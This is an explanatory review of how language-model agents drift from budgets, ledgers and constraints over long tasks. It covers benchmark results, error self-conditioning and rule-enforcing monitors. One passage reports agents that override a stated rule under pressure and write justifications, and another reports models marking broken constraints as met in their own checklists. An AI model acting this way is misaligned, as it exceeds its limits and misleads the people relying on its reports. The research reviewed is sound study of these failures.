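In EnterpriseArena, an agent acts as a company's chief financial officer and can take only one action each month. It can try to raise money, do nothing, or close the books, which reconciles all records into accurate financial statements. An agent that closes the books therefore can't try to raise money that month. A request for money may fail, and if it succeeds, the funds arrive one to six months later. The agent can check its current cash at any time, but without recent statements it doesn't know how profitable the company is or what it owes.

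| | Runs that lasted 132 months | Share of actions spent closing the books |
|---|---|---|
| Two finance professionals | 100% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 10.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0.6% |

Han and colleagues report that 16% of the models' runs survived. That figure appears to leave out Gemini 3.1 Pro, since the other ten models average exactly 16% and all eleven average 19%. Five of the models survived none of their runs.

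Closing the books was much more loosely linked to survival among the models than among the professionals, who closed them almost every month and always survived. Mistral-Small-24B closed the books in a fifth of its actions and failed every time, while Qwen3.5-397B almost never did and still survived one run in five. The timing of fundraising seems to have mattered more. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the simulated economy turned down. The professionals had built up a large reserve in the first 20 months, and Qwen3.5-9B had raised more money than any other model. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months, until the cash ran out. It could have looked up the falling balance at any point, so better bookkeeping alone would not have saved the company.

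These models are now several versions old, and a nine-billion-parameter model did better than much larger ones, so the survival rates are a poor guide to how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

Models must also retain the figures they obtain. A YC-Bench run takes hundreds of turns, and the software cuts old text from the model's context along the way. Only the notes the agent has written in a scratchpad file survive. Scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success across the 12 models. Only three models consistently finished above the starting $200,000. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, $1.27 million, and GLM-5 reached $1.21 million at about one eleventh of the computing cost.

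This is a correlation, and a model that plans well may simply also take more notes. Notes also can't prevent every failure. The main cause of bankruptcy, responsible for 47% of cases, was failing to recognise clients who were out to exploit the company. An agent can make this mistake even if its accounts are correct, although notes on bad clients could help it avoid accepting the same ones again.

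E-Commerce Bench has a similar arrangement, but its results are more mixed. Its software starts removing the oldest text when a transcript reaches 120,000 tokens, and agents can save up to 20 notes that are kept. Qwen3.5-Plus saved no notes in any of its five runs and went bankrupt in four. GPT-5.5 used its notes more than any other model, about 135 times per run, but still went bankrupt in two runs.

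In the same test, poor record-keeping may also have cost solvent businesses money. When agents bought an item again from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models overpaid. The researchers compared each price with the lowest one the agent had already obtained from that supplier, and found larger overpayments than if the same prices had come in random order. The software may have removed the earlier price from the context before a purchase, and the agent may not have written it down, but the experiment can't distinguish this from a failure to use prices that were still in the context.

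### Travel plans and their budgets

A model that plans a trip without tools has to add up the costs itself. TravelPlanner, a 2024 test with 1,225 requests, helped establish trip planning as a task for language models. An agent searches six travel databases and writes a plan for several days, and scripts then check whether the plan fits the available information, common sense and the traveller's hard constraints, including the budget. The main score is the final pass rate, the share of plans that satisfy all the constraints. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 0.6% for the original GPT-4-Turbo agent. Systems that combine a model with a solver, a program that searches for a plan satisfying all the rules, have since scored far higher.

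A score that requires a plan to meet every constraint falls as the number of constraints grows, just as a longer ledger is less likely to be free of errors. If plans had to meet nine independent constraints and each was met 95% of the time, only 63% of plans would pass. The score also doesn't show which constraint failed, so a low pass rate is not evidence that models have trouble with budgets in particular.

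TREK illustrates the difference with a newer model. It contains 533 solvable requests, and each plan is checked on up to nine measures and passes only if it is right on all of them. GPT-5.6 passed on 46.2% of the requests, while the median of the 15 agents was 6.6%. Yet GPT-5.6 scored at least 86.7% on every measure, including staying within budget, except for meeting needs that the traveller hadn't spelled out, such as suitable facilities for someone with a disability. It met those needs on 46.3% of the relevant tasks. Another 267 requests had no solution, and GPT-5.6 correctly refused 97% of them and named the reason. For a third of those, the budget was too small for any plan.

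*TravelEval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for budgets, but with older models. It tests seven models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,150 travel requests, using four prompting methods. No combination of model and prompting method kept even 40% of its plans within budget.

| Method | Plans within budget |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without tools | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o, without tools | 38.3% |
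| Claude Code, an agent with tools | 57.0% |
| Ordinary program that may exceed the budget somewhat | 62.7% |
| Ordinary program that gives priority to the budget | 92.2% |

Even the program written to tolerate some overspending stayed within budget more often than any of the models. The agent with tools did better than the models without them, but it also used a slightly newer version of Claude, so the tools may not account for the whole improvement.

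The agent kept 81% of its plans within budget on requests of medium difficulty, compared with 28% on hard ones. Its arithmetic was no worse on the hard requests, where the researchers' measure of deviation in calculated costs was 0.038, compared with 0.045 on medium ones. This suggests that most of the additional failures came from choosing hotels, transport and activities that cost too much, although an error of the same size is more likely to push a plan over budget when the budget is tight.

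Tight budgets alone probably can't explain the drop, because only 30% of the hard requests had one. If all of those had failed and the rest had gone as well as the medium requests, about 57% of the plans would still have been within budget. Hard requests also contained three or four preferences instead of one or two, and each additional preference rules out some of the cheaper options.

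## Finding out why the output drifts

An itinerary that ends $80 over budget doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have carried a wrong subtotal forward, made new arithmetic errors because its earlier sums contained many, or added everything correctly and booked the expensive hotel anyway. Giving it the right subtotal would fix the first problem but not the third. Researchers can identify the cause by changing one thing in the model's context and checking whether the next step improves.

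### Training on correct text

In standard training, a model predicts each token of an existing text from the original tokens before it, even where its own earlier predictions were wrong. If a ledger in the training data has the balance $1,385 and the model predicts $1,375, training penalises the error, but the model still predicts the next line from $1,385. It never practises continuing from $1,375, which it has to do if it makes the same error when generating a ledger itself.

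In 2015, Bengio and colleagues proposed addressing this problem by mixing some of the model's own predictions into the text it learns from. That same year, Ranzato and colleagues defined exposure bias and suggested that it could make errors accumulate. They proposed reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own outputs by rewarding the good ones.

The mathematics comes from imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert. A car that has seen only good driving has no examples of how to get back from the verge. Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed how badly this can turn out. If ε is the average error per step when everything before it is correct, then over T steps

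Tε ≤ expected total error ≤ T²ε

The lower limit applies if errors don't accumulate. The upper limit covers the worst case, in which one error spoils every step after it. The first error can happen at any of T steps, and it can spoil up to T steps. With a 1% error rate, a 100-line ledger would have one wrong line on average if errors didn't accumulate, and about 37 if every line after the first mistake were wrong too. In that worst case, doubling a short ledger from 10 lines to 20 almost quadruples the expected number of wrong lines, from 0.5 to 2.0.

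The bound gives only the worst case. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) measured how much error accumulates in practice, using a small version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. They gave it 20,000 openings from Wikipedia articles, let it continue each one up to a length of 512 tokens, and compared its predictions with those of a copy trained further on such articles, which stood in for the expert. The total error grew almost quadratically with length. It was 61% higher than the error rate on correct text implied with greedy decoding, and 39% higher with ordinary sampling. Errors did accumulate, but far less than in the worst case, which at 512 tokens would allow 512 times the error. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, doesn't capture this effect because testers compute it on correct text.

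In an earlier study, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found almost no effect from exposure bias. They had a model continue either real text or its own text of the same length. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real text should be clearly better, and the gap should widen as the opening gets longer. Across five measures of quality and diversity and openings of 20 to 60 tokens, the ratio of the two sets of scores stayed between 0.998 and 1.008. Scrambling the words of the real text made a larger difference, 6% to 10% on one of the measures, but even then the model went back to writing reasonable sentences.

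Length may explain part of the disagreement. If the excess error that Arora and colleagues found grows in proportion to length, it would be only about 7% at 60 tokens. The two studies also measured different things, and a passage can depart from an expert's predictions and still read well. Neither study's task closely resembles keeping a ledger, where one wrong balance makes the next one wrong.

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, doubts that the training method is at fault. A model with enough capacity, trained the same way, could match its training text exactly, so its own output would be no different from that text. On this view, exposure bias is an ordinary failure to generalise, and better models should show less of it. All three studies predate today's models, which are also trained by reinforcement learning on their own outputs.

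Training on faulty text doesn't necessarily teach models to correct their own mistakes. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) planted artificial mistakes in chains of reasoning and trained models to correct them. Performance hardly improved, even on simple tasks, because the artificial mistakes differed from the ones the models made.

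You can test for exposure bias in a ledger by replacing the model's earlier lines with correct lines from another source and checking whether the next line improves. The new lines have a different author and also contain no mistakes, so either difference could explain an improvement. To separate the two, you can also test the model on ledgers that it wrote itself and happened to get right. If it continues these just as well as the outside text, any improvement came from removing the mistakes rather than from changing the author.

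### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a simple task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn the user supplies one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and writes the new total without showing any intermediate steps.

The researchers ran seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters 100 times each. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. By the horizon formula, that implies an average step accuracy of at most about 95.5%.

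The models stayed near-perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers supplied directly, and faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

Step accuracy could have fallen during a run because the context grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer is correct, any loss since the first turn must come from length. Any further loss when some answers are wrong must come from the mistakes, because the length is the same.

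Both effects appeared. The second, self-conditioning, is a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

| Models | Turn 100, all earlier answers correct | Turn 100, errors planted |
|---|---|---|
| Open models up to 32 billion parameters, no reasoning | Below the first turn, but better in larger models | Falls further as errors increase |
| Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Nearly perfect | Still falls as errors increase |
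| Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on | Stable | Stable, even with every earlier answer wrong |

Larger models coped with length but not with their own earlier mistakes. Reasoning models, which write out working before they answer, coped with both in this task. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to pursue the right answer rather than continue the pattern in front of them. The software also removes the working from earlier turns, which may lead the model to approach each turn afresh. The working that the researchers inspected did not refer back to earlier answers.

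Simpler remedies helped less. Gemma3 models prompted to write out steps, without special training, still self-conditioned. Asking models to re-check their previous total before each turn helped Gemma3 until the extra text filled its context. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Deleting old turns worked better. Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer when its context held only the latest few turns, and the fewer it held, the better it did. This is safe when the next total depends only on the last total and the new number, as with a card balance. It isn't safe when the model still needs an older line, such as one recording an unpaid bill 40 lines ago. Deleting turns also shortens the context and removes earlier mistakes at the same time, so the improvement doesn't show which one caused the drift.

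### Does the effect hold up?

Work from 2026 mostly supports self-conditioning but casts doubt on whether reasoning always removes it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks with failed attempts in the models' context. Performance dropped by 10% to 20%, and the new attempts contained errors similar in structure to the old ones. Neither external feedback nor successful checking by the model itself eliminated the effect, and cleaning up the context recovered only part of the loss. A running total may be easier to protect because a model can ignore the old totals and add the numbers again, whereas a failed solution also contains a wrong approach that the model may follow.

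Small models acting as agents show the same tendency. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), they repeated a tool call that had just failed. A second failure of the same call increased the effect by 3.33 nats, a factor of about 28. Rewording the error message made almost no difference, but including another copy of the failed call in the message made repetition about twice as likely. The models therefore seem more likely to be copying the call than misunderstanding the message.

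*The Cost of Failure* (2026) measures the share of an agent's history taken up by failed actions and the responses to them. A larger share is associated with lower success, including in advanced closed models. The paper warns that a difficult task both causes more failures along the way and makes final success less likely, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from planted errors.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) is the closest follow-up to the running-sum experiment and uses Qwen3 models in the same size range. It scores the parts of each step separately and compares inserted blocks of text with irrelevant text, a control that the original experiment lacked. The inserted blocks damaged a counter that the model wrote and read back at every step far more than the processing within a step. The running balance in a ledger corresponds to that counter.

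### A wrong figure carried forward

Self-conditioning produces new mistakes. But even if the model makes no more mistakes, a single one can make every later balance wrong, as the $10 slip did in the card ledger. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) calls this "history error accumulation".

Scoring each line twice distinguishes an old error carried forward from self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. The first check is whether the new balance follows from the one printed above it, and the second is whether it matches the true balance. If the model is carrying an old error forward, its lines pass the first check and fail the second by the same amount each time. If it self-conditions, it fails the first check more often as mistakes accumulate.

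A tester who inserts an error should also read how the model responds to it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers inserted errors into models' written reasoning and let the models continue.

| What the model did | Share, sorted by fixed rules | Share, corrected by a judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the right answer without addressing the error | 38.7% | 45.3% |
| Corrected the error | 18.3% | 26.9% |
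| Carried the error into a wrong answer | 43.0% | 27.8% |

By the corrected count, almost three quarters of the planted errors did not harm the answer. In a ledger, the model probably has fewer ways to work around a wrong balance. The results of Wu and colleagues suggest planting errors from the model's own earlier ledgers, rather than invented ones, as a further precaution.

### Rules that a model can restate and still breaks

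A model can have the card's limit in its context and quote it correctly when asked, yet still produce a ledger that exceeds it. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) measured how often similar failures occur in research proposals. The benchmark, DriftBench, has 38 briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints. Over six turns, a simulated user presses the model to make its proposal more novel, strengthen the design or add a component. After each of the first five turns, the model must restate the constraints in a separate conversation, which is never added to the main one.

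The "knows-but-violates" rate is the share of these runs in which the model restates the constraints correctly but its final proposal stretches or breaks at least one. Two judge models scored the proposals and disagreed a lot.

| Model | Rate, Claude Opus 4.6 judging | Rate, GPT-5.4 judging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
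| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

These rates overstate how often models plainly broke a rule. In 91% of the cases that Claude Opus 4.6 counted, it judged the constraint stretched rather than violated. Human raters found an outright violation in 8% of proposals written in one go and in 37% of those written under pressure, so pressure does matter. But some of the problem was there from the start, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate was already 42% after its first turn and rose to 79% after the second.

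Forgetting can't explain the results, because the models restated the constraints with 97% accuracy and the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the context window. The models also didn't catch the problem in their final checklists, where they marked 223 of 229 stretched or broken constraints as met and flagged none. Resource limits, the type of constraint closest to a budget, had the highest failure rate. Models failed to satisfy 19.8% of them, compared with 2.5% of prohibitions.

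Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, used a different benchmark with a similar name, DRIFT-BENCH, and checked answers with a solver instead of a judge. Its 816 problems involve scheduling events, seating guests or completing logic grids. Each runs for four to ten turns, and every turn adds one to three constraints. Software keeps a list of the constraints so far, and the solver checks whether the list is consistent and whether the model's answer obeys it. When a check fails, the model gets up to two more tries.

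In 98% to 100% of the errors that remained after these retries in each of the four open models, the list was consistent but the answer broke a constraint on it. Kawada concludes that models rarely contradict themselves but forget earlier commitments. The rarity of contradictions is partly built into the test, because every problem has a solution at every turn, so the list can become contradictory only if the software records a constraint wrongly.

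The evidence for forgetting is also weak, because a roughly constant chance of breaking each constraint would account for most of the decline in accuracy. With retries, gpt-oss-120b answered 93% of first turns correctly but only 40% of tenth turns. Kawada considers this decline too steep for a fixed risk per constraint, but the tenth turn has about ten times as many constraints, so a fixed risk would predict 0.93 to the power 10, or 48%. For Qwen3-8B, which fell from 72% to 6%, the same calculation gives 4%.

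Putting the list of constraints in the prompt did not consistently help, which suggests that forgetting is not the main problem. Without retries, the list raised accuracy from 51.8% to 53.7% for gpt-oss-20b but lowered it from 52.1% to 50.0% for gpt-oss-120b and from 28.2% to 25.2% for Qwen3-8B. The change for the fourth model was too small to tell from chance. Finding a seating plan that satisfies a dozen rules is hard even when the prompt lists them all.

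An experiment on travel planning separates whether a model has the rules from whether its plans satisfy them. In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, Li, Jiang and Li (2026) built a method that infers a user's requirements from feedback on trial plans and tests each suspected requirement before accepting it. They ran it with two models on the same 50 TravelPlanner requests.

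| Model | All requirements identified | Plans that passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% | 90% |

The two systems collected the requirements about equally well, but the weaker model could seldom turn them into a valid plan. Its 16% success rate comes from only 50 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%, still far below 90%. The stronger model passed slightly more plans than it had complete sets of requirements for, since a plan can satisfy a rule by luck. Repeating the budget to the weaker model would probably achieve little.

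Some tasks have no valid answer. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave agents rules that clashed with the user's goal, such as a ban on flights together with a deadline that only a flight could meet. They report that agents recognised the rule, overrode it and wrote a justification. Jiang and Tang also extended ordinary TravelPlanner tasks beyond 50 steps and found that compliance with hard constraints fell more than compliance with common-sense ones. Before calling a violation drift, a tester should have a program confirm that an acceptable next step existed. Sometimes no such step exists because of the model's earlier choices, which is a failure to plan ahead.

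### Does attention to the limit fade?

A common and plausible hypothesis is that models break limits because their attention to them fades. The limit is at the top of the prompt, and as hundreds of entries follow, the attention mechanism has to spread its weight over more tokens. Kruthof points out that a model's ability to restate a constraint on request doesn't show how much the constraint influences the model while it is writing. In DriftBench, the one model with a clear turn-by-turn decline lost most of its adherence at the second turn, which is too early for a gradual loss of attention.

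A proper test would count violations while changing only the distance between the limit and the next entry. Some ledgers would have harmless filler between the two, with entries and balances unchanged. Another version would place the limit directly before the next entry, and a control would place an irrelevant sentence of the same length there. If attention fades, violations should rise with distance and fall when the limit moves closer, while the irrelevant sentence should have no effect.

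Even that result would leave some doubt, because repeating a limit also signals that it is important. Someone with access to the model's internals could increase the attention on the limit's tokens directly and see whether violations fall. Low attention on those tokens wouldn't be enough to establish the cause, since the model may already have passed the information on to later tokens.

Reminders help some models. In DriftBench, reminders of the brief after the second and fourth turns lowered Qwen3-235B's knows-but-violates rate from 55% to 36%, but Llama-3.3-70B's rate stayed above 90%. A tester therefore has to try reminders on the specific model being used.

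### Drift that levels off

Drift doesn't have to keep growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, followed three open models through short conversations and measured at each turn how far their next-token probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for staying on task. The distance fluctuated around a stable level instead of climbing. They describe it with a simple recurrence:

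next distance = current distance + systematic change + noise − effect of reminders

If the systematic change reduces large distances, the distance settles at the level where that change is zero. To find that level, the researchers fitted a straight line, a + bD, to the change from one turn to the next, where D is the current distance. If b is negative, the level is −a/b. Reminders of the user's goal lowered the level from 20.4 to 17.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

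A negative b is not strong evidence of a restoring pull, because measurement noise alone can produce it. When noise makes one reading unusually high, the next tends to be lower. One of the two tasks also ran for only eight turns, which may be too few to show slow growth.

The larger problem for a budget is that the study measures distance per turn, so a steady overspend, like the $3 a day in the earlier example, counts as stable. Drift in a model's behavior can therefore level off while the total overspend keeps growing at a constant rate.

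### Running the tests on a ledger

All these comparisons can start from the same saved ledgers. An experimenter can stop each ledger at a fixed line, such as line 60, make several copies, change one thing in each, and have the model write only line 61, because new mistakes in a longer continuation would make the copies harder to compare. The experimenter can then record whether the new balance follows from the printed one, whether it matches the true one, and whether the entry breaks the limit.

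Length and earlier mistakes need three versions of the context. Here is an invented set of results, counting a line as wrong if it doesn't follow from the balance printed above it:

| Context before line 61 | Wrong lines |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6% |
| Full length, earlier mistakes corrected | 4% |
| Shortened, with the correct balance, limit and unpaid bills kept | 1% |

Correcting the mistakes lowers the rate from 6% to 4%, which suggests self-conditioning. Shortening the corrected text lowers it to 1%, which suggests that length also matters. The remaining 1% would occur even with a short ledger. Without the middle row, a tester would see only the drop from 6% to 1% and couldn't tell whether the corrections or the shorter text caused it. Zhao's restarted chains present the same difficulty.

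A test needs about 1,140 lines per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 4% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level. The lines should come from many different ledgers, since continuations of the same ledger tend to succeed or fail together.

If the older lines still contain mistakes, they no longer add up once the true balance is supplied, and the model may react to the mismatch. A short note that the balance comes from the bank's records reduces this problem, and using a copy with the whole history corrected avoids it.

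| Change to the context | If the result improves | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the history and keep its length | Earlier mistakes were causing new ones. | Test length next, then the difficulty of the step itself. |
| Restate the limit beside the next entry, with an irrelevant sentence as a control | The limit had too little influence where it stood. Fading attention is one possible reason. | If the model can quote the limit, look for a conflicting request, a problem too hard for the model, or a lack of valid options. |
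| Supply the true balance and leave the older lines alone | The model was carrying a wrong figure forward. | The model is making new arithmetic errors, or its figures are right and its choices cost too much. |
| Shorten the context and keep the balance, limit and unpaid bills | Length is the cause if correcting the full history had not helped. If it had, earlier mistakes are at least part of the cause. | Neither length nor earlier mistakes explain the errors, so examine the single step. |

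## Turning requirements into rules a program can check

A person understands "keep the card under its limit and pay the bills on time", but a program needs to know which numbers to store, how each entry changes them, and which comparison decides whether an entry may stand. Yuan and colleagues express this with a few symbols. They write s for the state and x for the proposed step. An update rule gives the state after the step:

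s' = f(s, x)

Every requirement becomes a test on the state and the step:

g(s, x) ≤ 0

The step passes if g is zero or negative. A checker runs all the tests first and applies the update only if the step passes every one.

### The card ledger as arithmetic

The card ledger's state consists of the balance b, the unpaid bills with their due dates, and the active subscriptions with the dates of their next charges. A step has a date, an amount a and a type, such as purchase or payment. The balance after the step is b'.

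| Requirement | How the step changes the state | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct balance | A purchase, fee or interest charge adds a to b; a payment to the card subtracts it | Size of the gap between the printed balance and b' ≤ 0 |
| Credit limit | Same as above | b' − 2,000 ≤ 0 |
| Due date | Paying a bill removes it from the list | Step's date − due date ≤ 0, for every unpaid bill |
| Recurring charge | A charge moves that subscription's next date on by a month | Step's date − next charge date ≤ 0, for every subscription |

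The earlier $620 purchase on a balance of $1,385 gives g = 5, so the checker rejects it and can state in its violation report that the purchase is $5 over the limit. For a rule with no amount to measure, such as "the date must exist", g can be 1 when the rule is broken and 0 when it is satisfied.

The date tests catch missing entries. If the electricity bill is due on the 15th and still unpaid, any entry dated the 16th gives g = 1. The checker rejects that entry even though nothing is wrong with it, so the ledger can't continue past the deadline without the payment. Subscriptions also need a test that each charge falls exactly on its scheduled date. The first charge moves that date to the next month, so a duplicate fails.

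### Which rules a step-by-step checker can enforce

Some requirements don't fit this form. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only under three conditions:

- A single run is enough to decide whether the program broke the rule.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that follows can repair it.
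- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules of this kind, such as the credit limit, safety properties. "The customer eventually pays off the card" is not a safety property, because a later payment could always clear the balance, so no line of the ledger can break the rule. Adding a deadline, such as 31 December, makes it one. "Spending across 1,000 generated customers should look realistic" is not a safety property either, because no single ledger can satisfy or break it.

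Even when enforcing a safety property, a monitor that can only stop a program can't make it act. Schneider gives the example of a seller who must serve a customer after taking payment. The monitor can forbid every other action after the payment, but the seller can still do nothing. Similarly, the due-date test blocks entries after the 15th until the electricity payment appears, but a model that ends its ledger on the 14th without recording the payment passes every test.

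The program can close this gap by treating the end of the document as a step with its own tests. For example, it can check that the ledger reaches the last day of the period and that every bill due by then is paid. The same step can check requirements that apply to the finished document as a whole, such as budget shares adding up to 100%.

Deadlines are also hard to enforce, because a monitor can stop a program but can't stop time from passing. Schneider therefore excludes rules such as "no user waits more than 60 seconds" from the enforceable ones, even though a violation would show at a definite point. A limit of 60 program steps would be enforceable. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) adds this distinction to the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a three-minute ban on logins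 after a failed attempt, because it can block the login. But it can't enforce delivery within three minutes of a request, because the passage of time causes the violation.

A generated ledger avoids the problem because its dates are only fields in the entries, so the checker can reject any entry dated the 16th or later until the ledger records the payment. An agent that pays real bills can't delay the 16th, so its checker must act earlier. For example, a rule could allow no other spending after the 12th until the agent has paid the bill.

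Safety properties combine easily. If several monitors run side by side and each can reject a step, together they enforce all their rules. A developer can therefore write one small test per requirement and add more tests later.

### Adding, dropping and holding back steps

A monitor can do more than stop a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, describe monitors that can drop single actions, insert new ones, or do both. They call a monitor that can do both an edit automaton. In a ledger, such a checker could drop a duplicate charge. It could also write a subscription charge itself on the scheduled date, which is how Yuan and colleagues handle subscriptions.

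A monitor that can both drop and insert actions can also delay them. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker imagine a market where anyone who takes some apples must pay for the same number, in either order. If a customer takes the apples first, a monitor that can only stop the customer has no good option. If it allows the action, the payment may never come, and if it stops the customer, it may prevent a purchase that the next action would have made valid. An edit automaton holds back the first action and releases both when the customer pays.

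For finite sequences, this method can enforce any rule that a program can evaluate. The monitor holds everything back until the sequence so far is valid, then releases it. For example, a checker can keep a draft household budget private until the shares total 100%. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) applies this approach to text that a model streams to a user, checking each chunk before releasing it.

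Holding back an action works only while nothing outside the system depends on it. In a 2005 follow-up, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, the same three researchers point out that a monitor can't hold back an email and then wait for the reply. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a similar limit for checkers that must decide on each action of an AI agent before it takes effect. If a rule requires every payment to be confirmed later, a checker that allows a payment can't recover the money if the confirmation never comes. A checker that blocks the payment may reject a sequence in which the confirmation would have followed. Letting the checker substitute a different action doesn't allow it to enforce more rules. A checker for a draft ledger can therefore enforce some rules that a checker for live payments can't.

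### Dead ends and reserved money

A sequence can pass every test so far and still be beyond saving. Suppose a model plans ten days of spending with $1,000, and a rent payment of $400 is due on day ten. One checker tests only the total. Another also reserves money for the rent for as long as it is unpaid:

g = spent so far + a + rent still unpaid after this step − 1,000

| Proposed step | g, total only | g, with the rent reserved |
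|---|---|---|
| Purchase that brings spending to $600 on day six | −400, accept | 0, accept |
| Another $100 on day nine | −300, accept | 100, reject |
| Rent of $400 on day ten | 100, reject | 0, accept |

With the first checker, the model reaches day ten with $300 left. Paying the rent would exceed the total, and not paying would miss the deadline. No violation report can help, because the model has no acceptable step left to propose. The second checker limits other spending to $600, so the rent always fits. When the model pays it, the reserve falls to zero and spending rises by the same $400.

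Subtracting future bills from the total is enough only if all the money is available at the start. If the model instead has $600, receives $400 in wages on day eight and owes the rent on day seven, the totals are the same, but it can spend only $200 before the rent is due. For every future date, the program should therefore calculate the current cash plus the income due by then, minus the bills due by then. The proposed purchase must not exceed the smallest of these results or today's cash, whichever is lower.

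Researchers in reinforcement learning use the same idea, which they call shielding, to keep a learning program away from dangerous situations. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compare it to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Their worked example is a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Once the inflow valve opens, it has to stay open for at least three seconds, and up to 2 litres a second may flow in while nothing flows out. Opening it at 94 litres could bring the tank to 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

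A shield can act before the learner chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterward, by replacing the choice if it is unsafe. In the second arrangement, the learner can also rank actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation that the shield could no longer prevent.

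This guarantee depends on a model of what the surroundings might do, and the shield has to allow for the worst case in that model. In the ten-day budget, nothing happens except what the language model proposes, so one valid way to finish is enough. If a $150 repair could come up at any time, the checker would have to reserve $550 and limit other spending to $450. A $300 repair that the checker's builder hadn't foreseen could still leave the rent unpaid.

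Language models are poor at judging whether a plan is still possible. In *BAGEN* (2026), models judged partway through a task whether they could finish within their budget. On runs that eventually failed, they still answered "feasible" more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and most of the change in their answers came in the last fifth. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that systems built on language models rarely recognised an unachievable goal. GPT-5.6 did much better on the impossible trips in TREK, but those trips were impossible from the start rather than becoming impossible along the way.

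### Checking whether a valid ending still exists

To avoid dead ends, a checker should accept a step only if it leaves at least one valid completion. For a budget, the money spent plus the cost of the cheapest valid completion must not exceed the total. The hard part is finding that cheapest completion.

Checking whether an acceptable ending is still reachable is easy when the remaining obligations are fixed, as with the rent, or when the remaining choices don't affect each other. It is also easy when there are few possible states, because a program can work backwards from the end. It marks the acceptable final states, then every earlier state that can reach a marked one in one step. In whole dollars, the ten-day budget has about 20,000 states (ten days, 1,001 possible amounts left, and rent paid or unpaid), which a computer can go through almost instantly. The game that Alshiekh and colleagues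 solved for the water tank had 602 states.

The problem becomes hard when choices interact. Suppose a bookkeeper has to find which of 50 invoices add up to exactly $10,000, the amount of a bank transfer. There are 2⁵⁰ possible selections, about a quadrillion. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A program can still solve this instance in about 50 million operations by keeping a table of which totals up to 1,000,000 cents are reachable and updating it once per invoice. But the table grows quickly if the selection must match several totals at once. Choices also interact in travel plans, where the cost of visiting ten cities depends on the order.

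Constraint solvers narrow the search by removing values that can't be part of any solution. *Constrained Sequential Inference in Machine Learning Using Constraint Programming* (2025) gives an example with three numbers. The first may be 0, 1 or 2, and the other two may be 1, 2 or 3. All three must differ, the last two must add up to 5, and the first plus the third must exceed 2. The sum rules out 1 for the last two numbers, so they must be 2 and 3 in some order. The first number therefore can't be 2, which leaves four combinations. Three of them meet the last condition: (0, 2, 3), (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2).

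The solver can also estimate how many solutions remain after each choice. Here, starting with 1 leaves two and starting with 0 leaves one. Exact counting is intractable in general but efficient for many common constraints. Some systems use such estimates to steer a model's choice of tokens.

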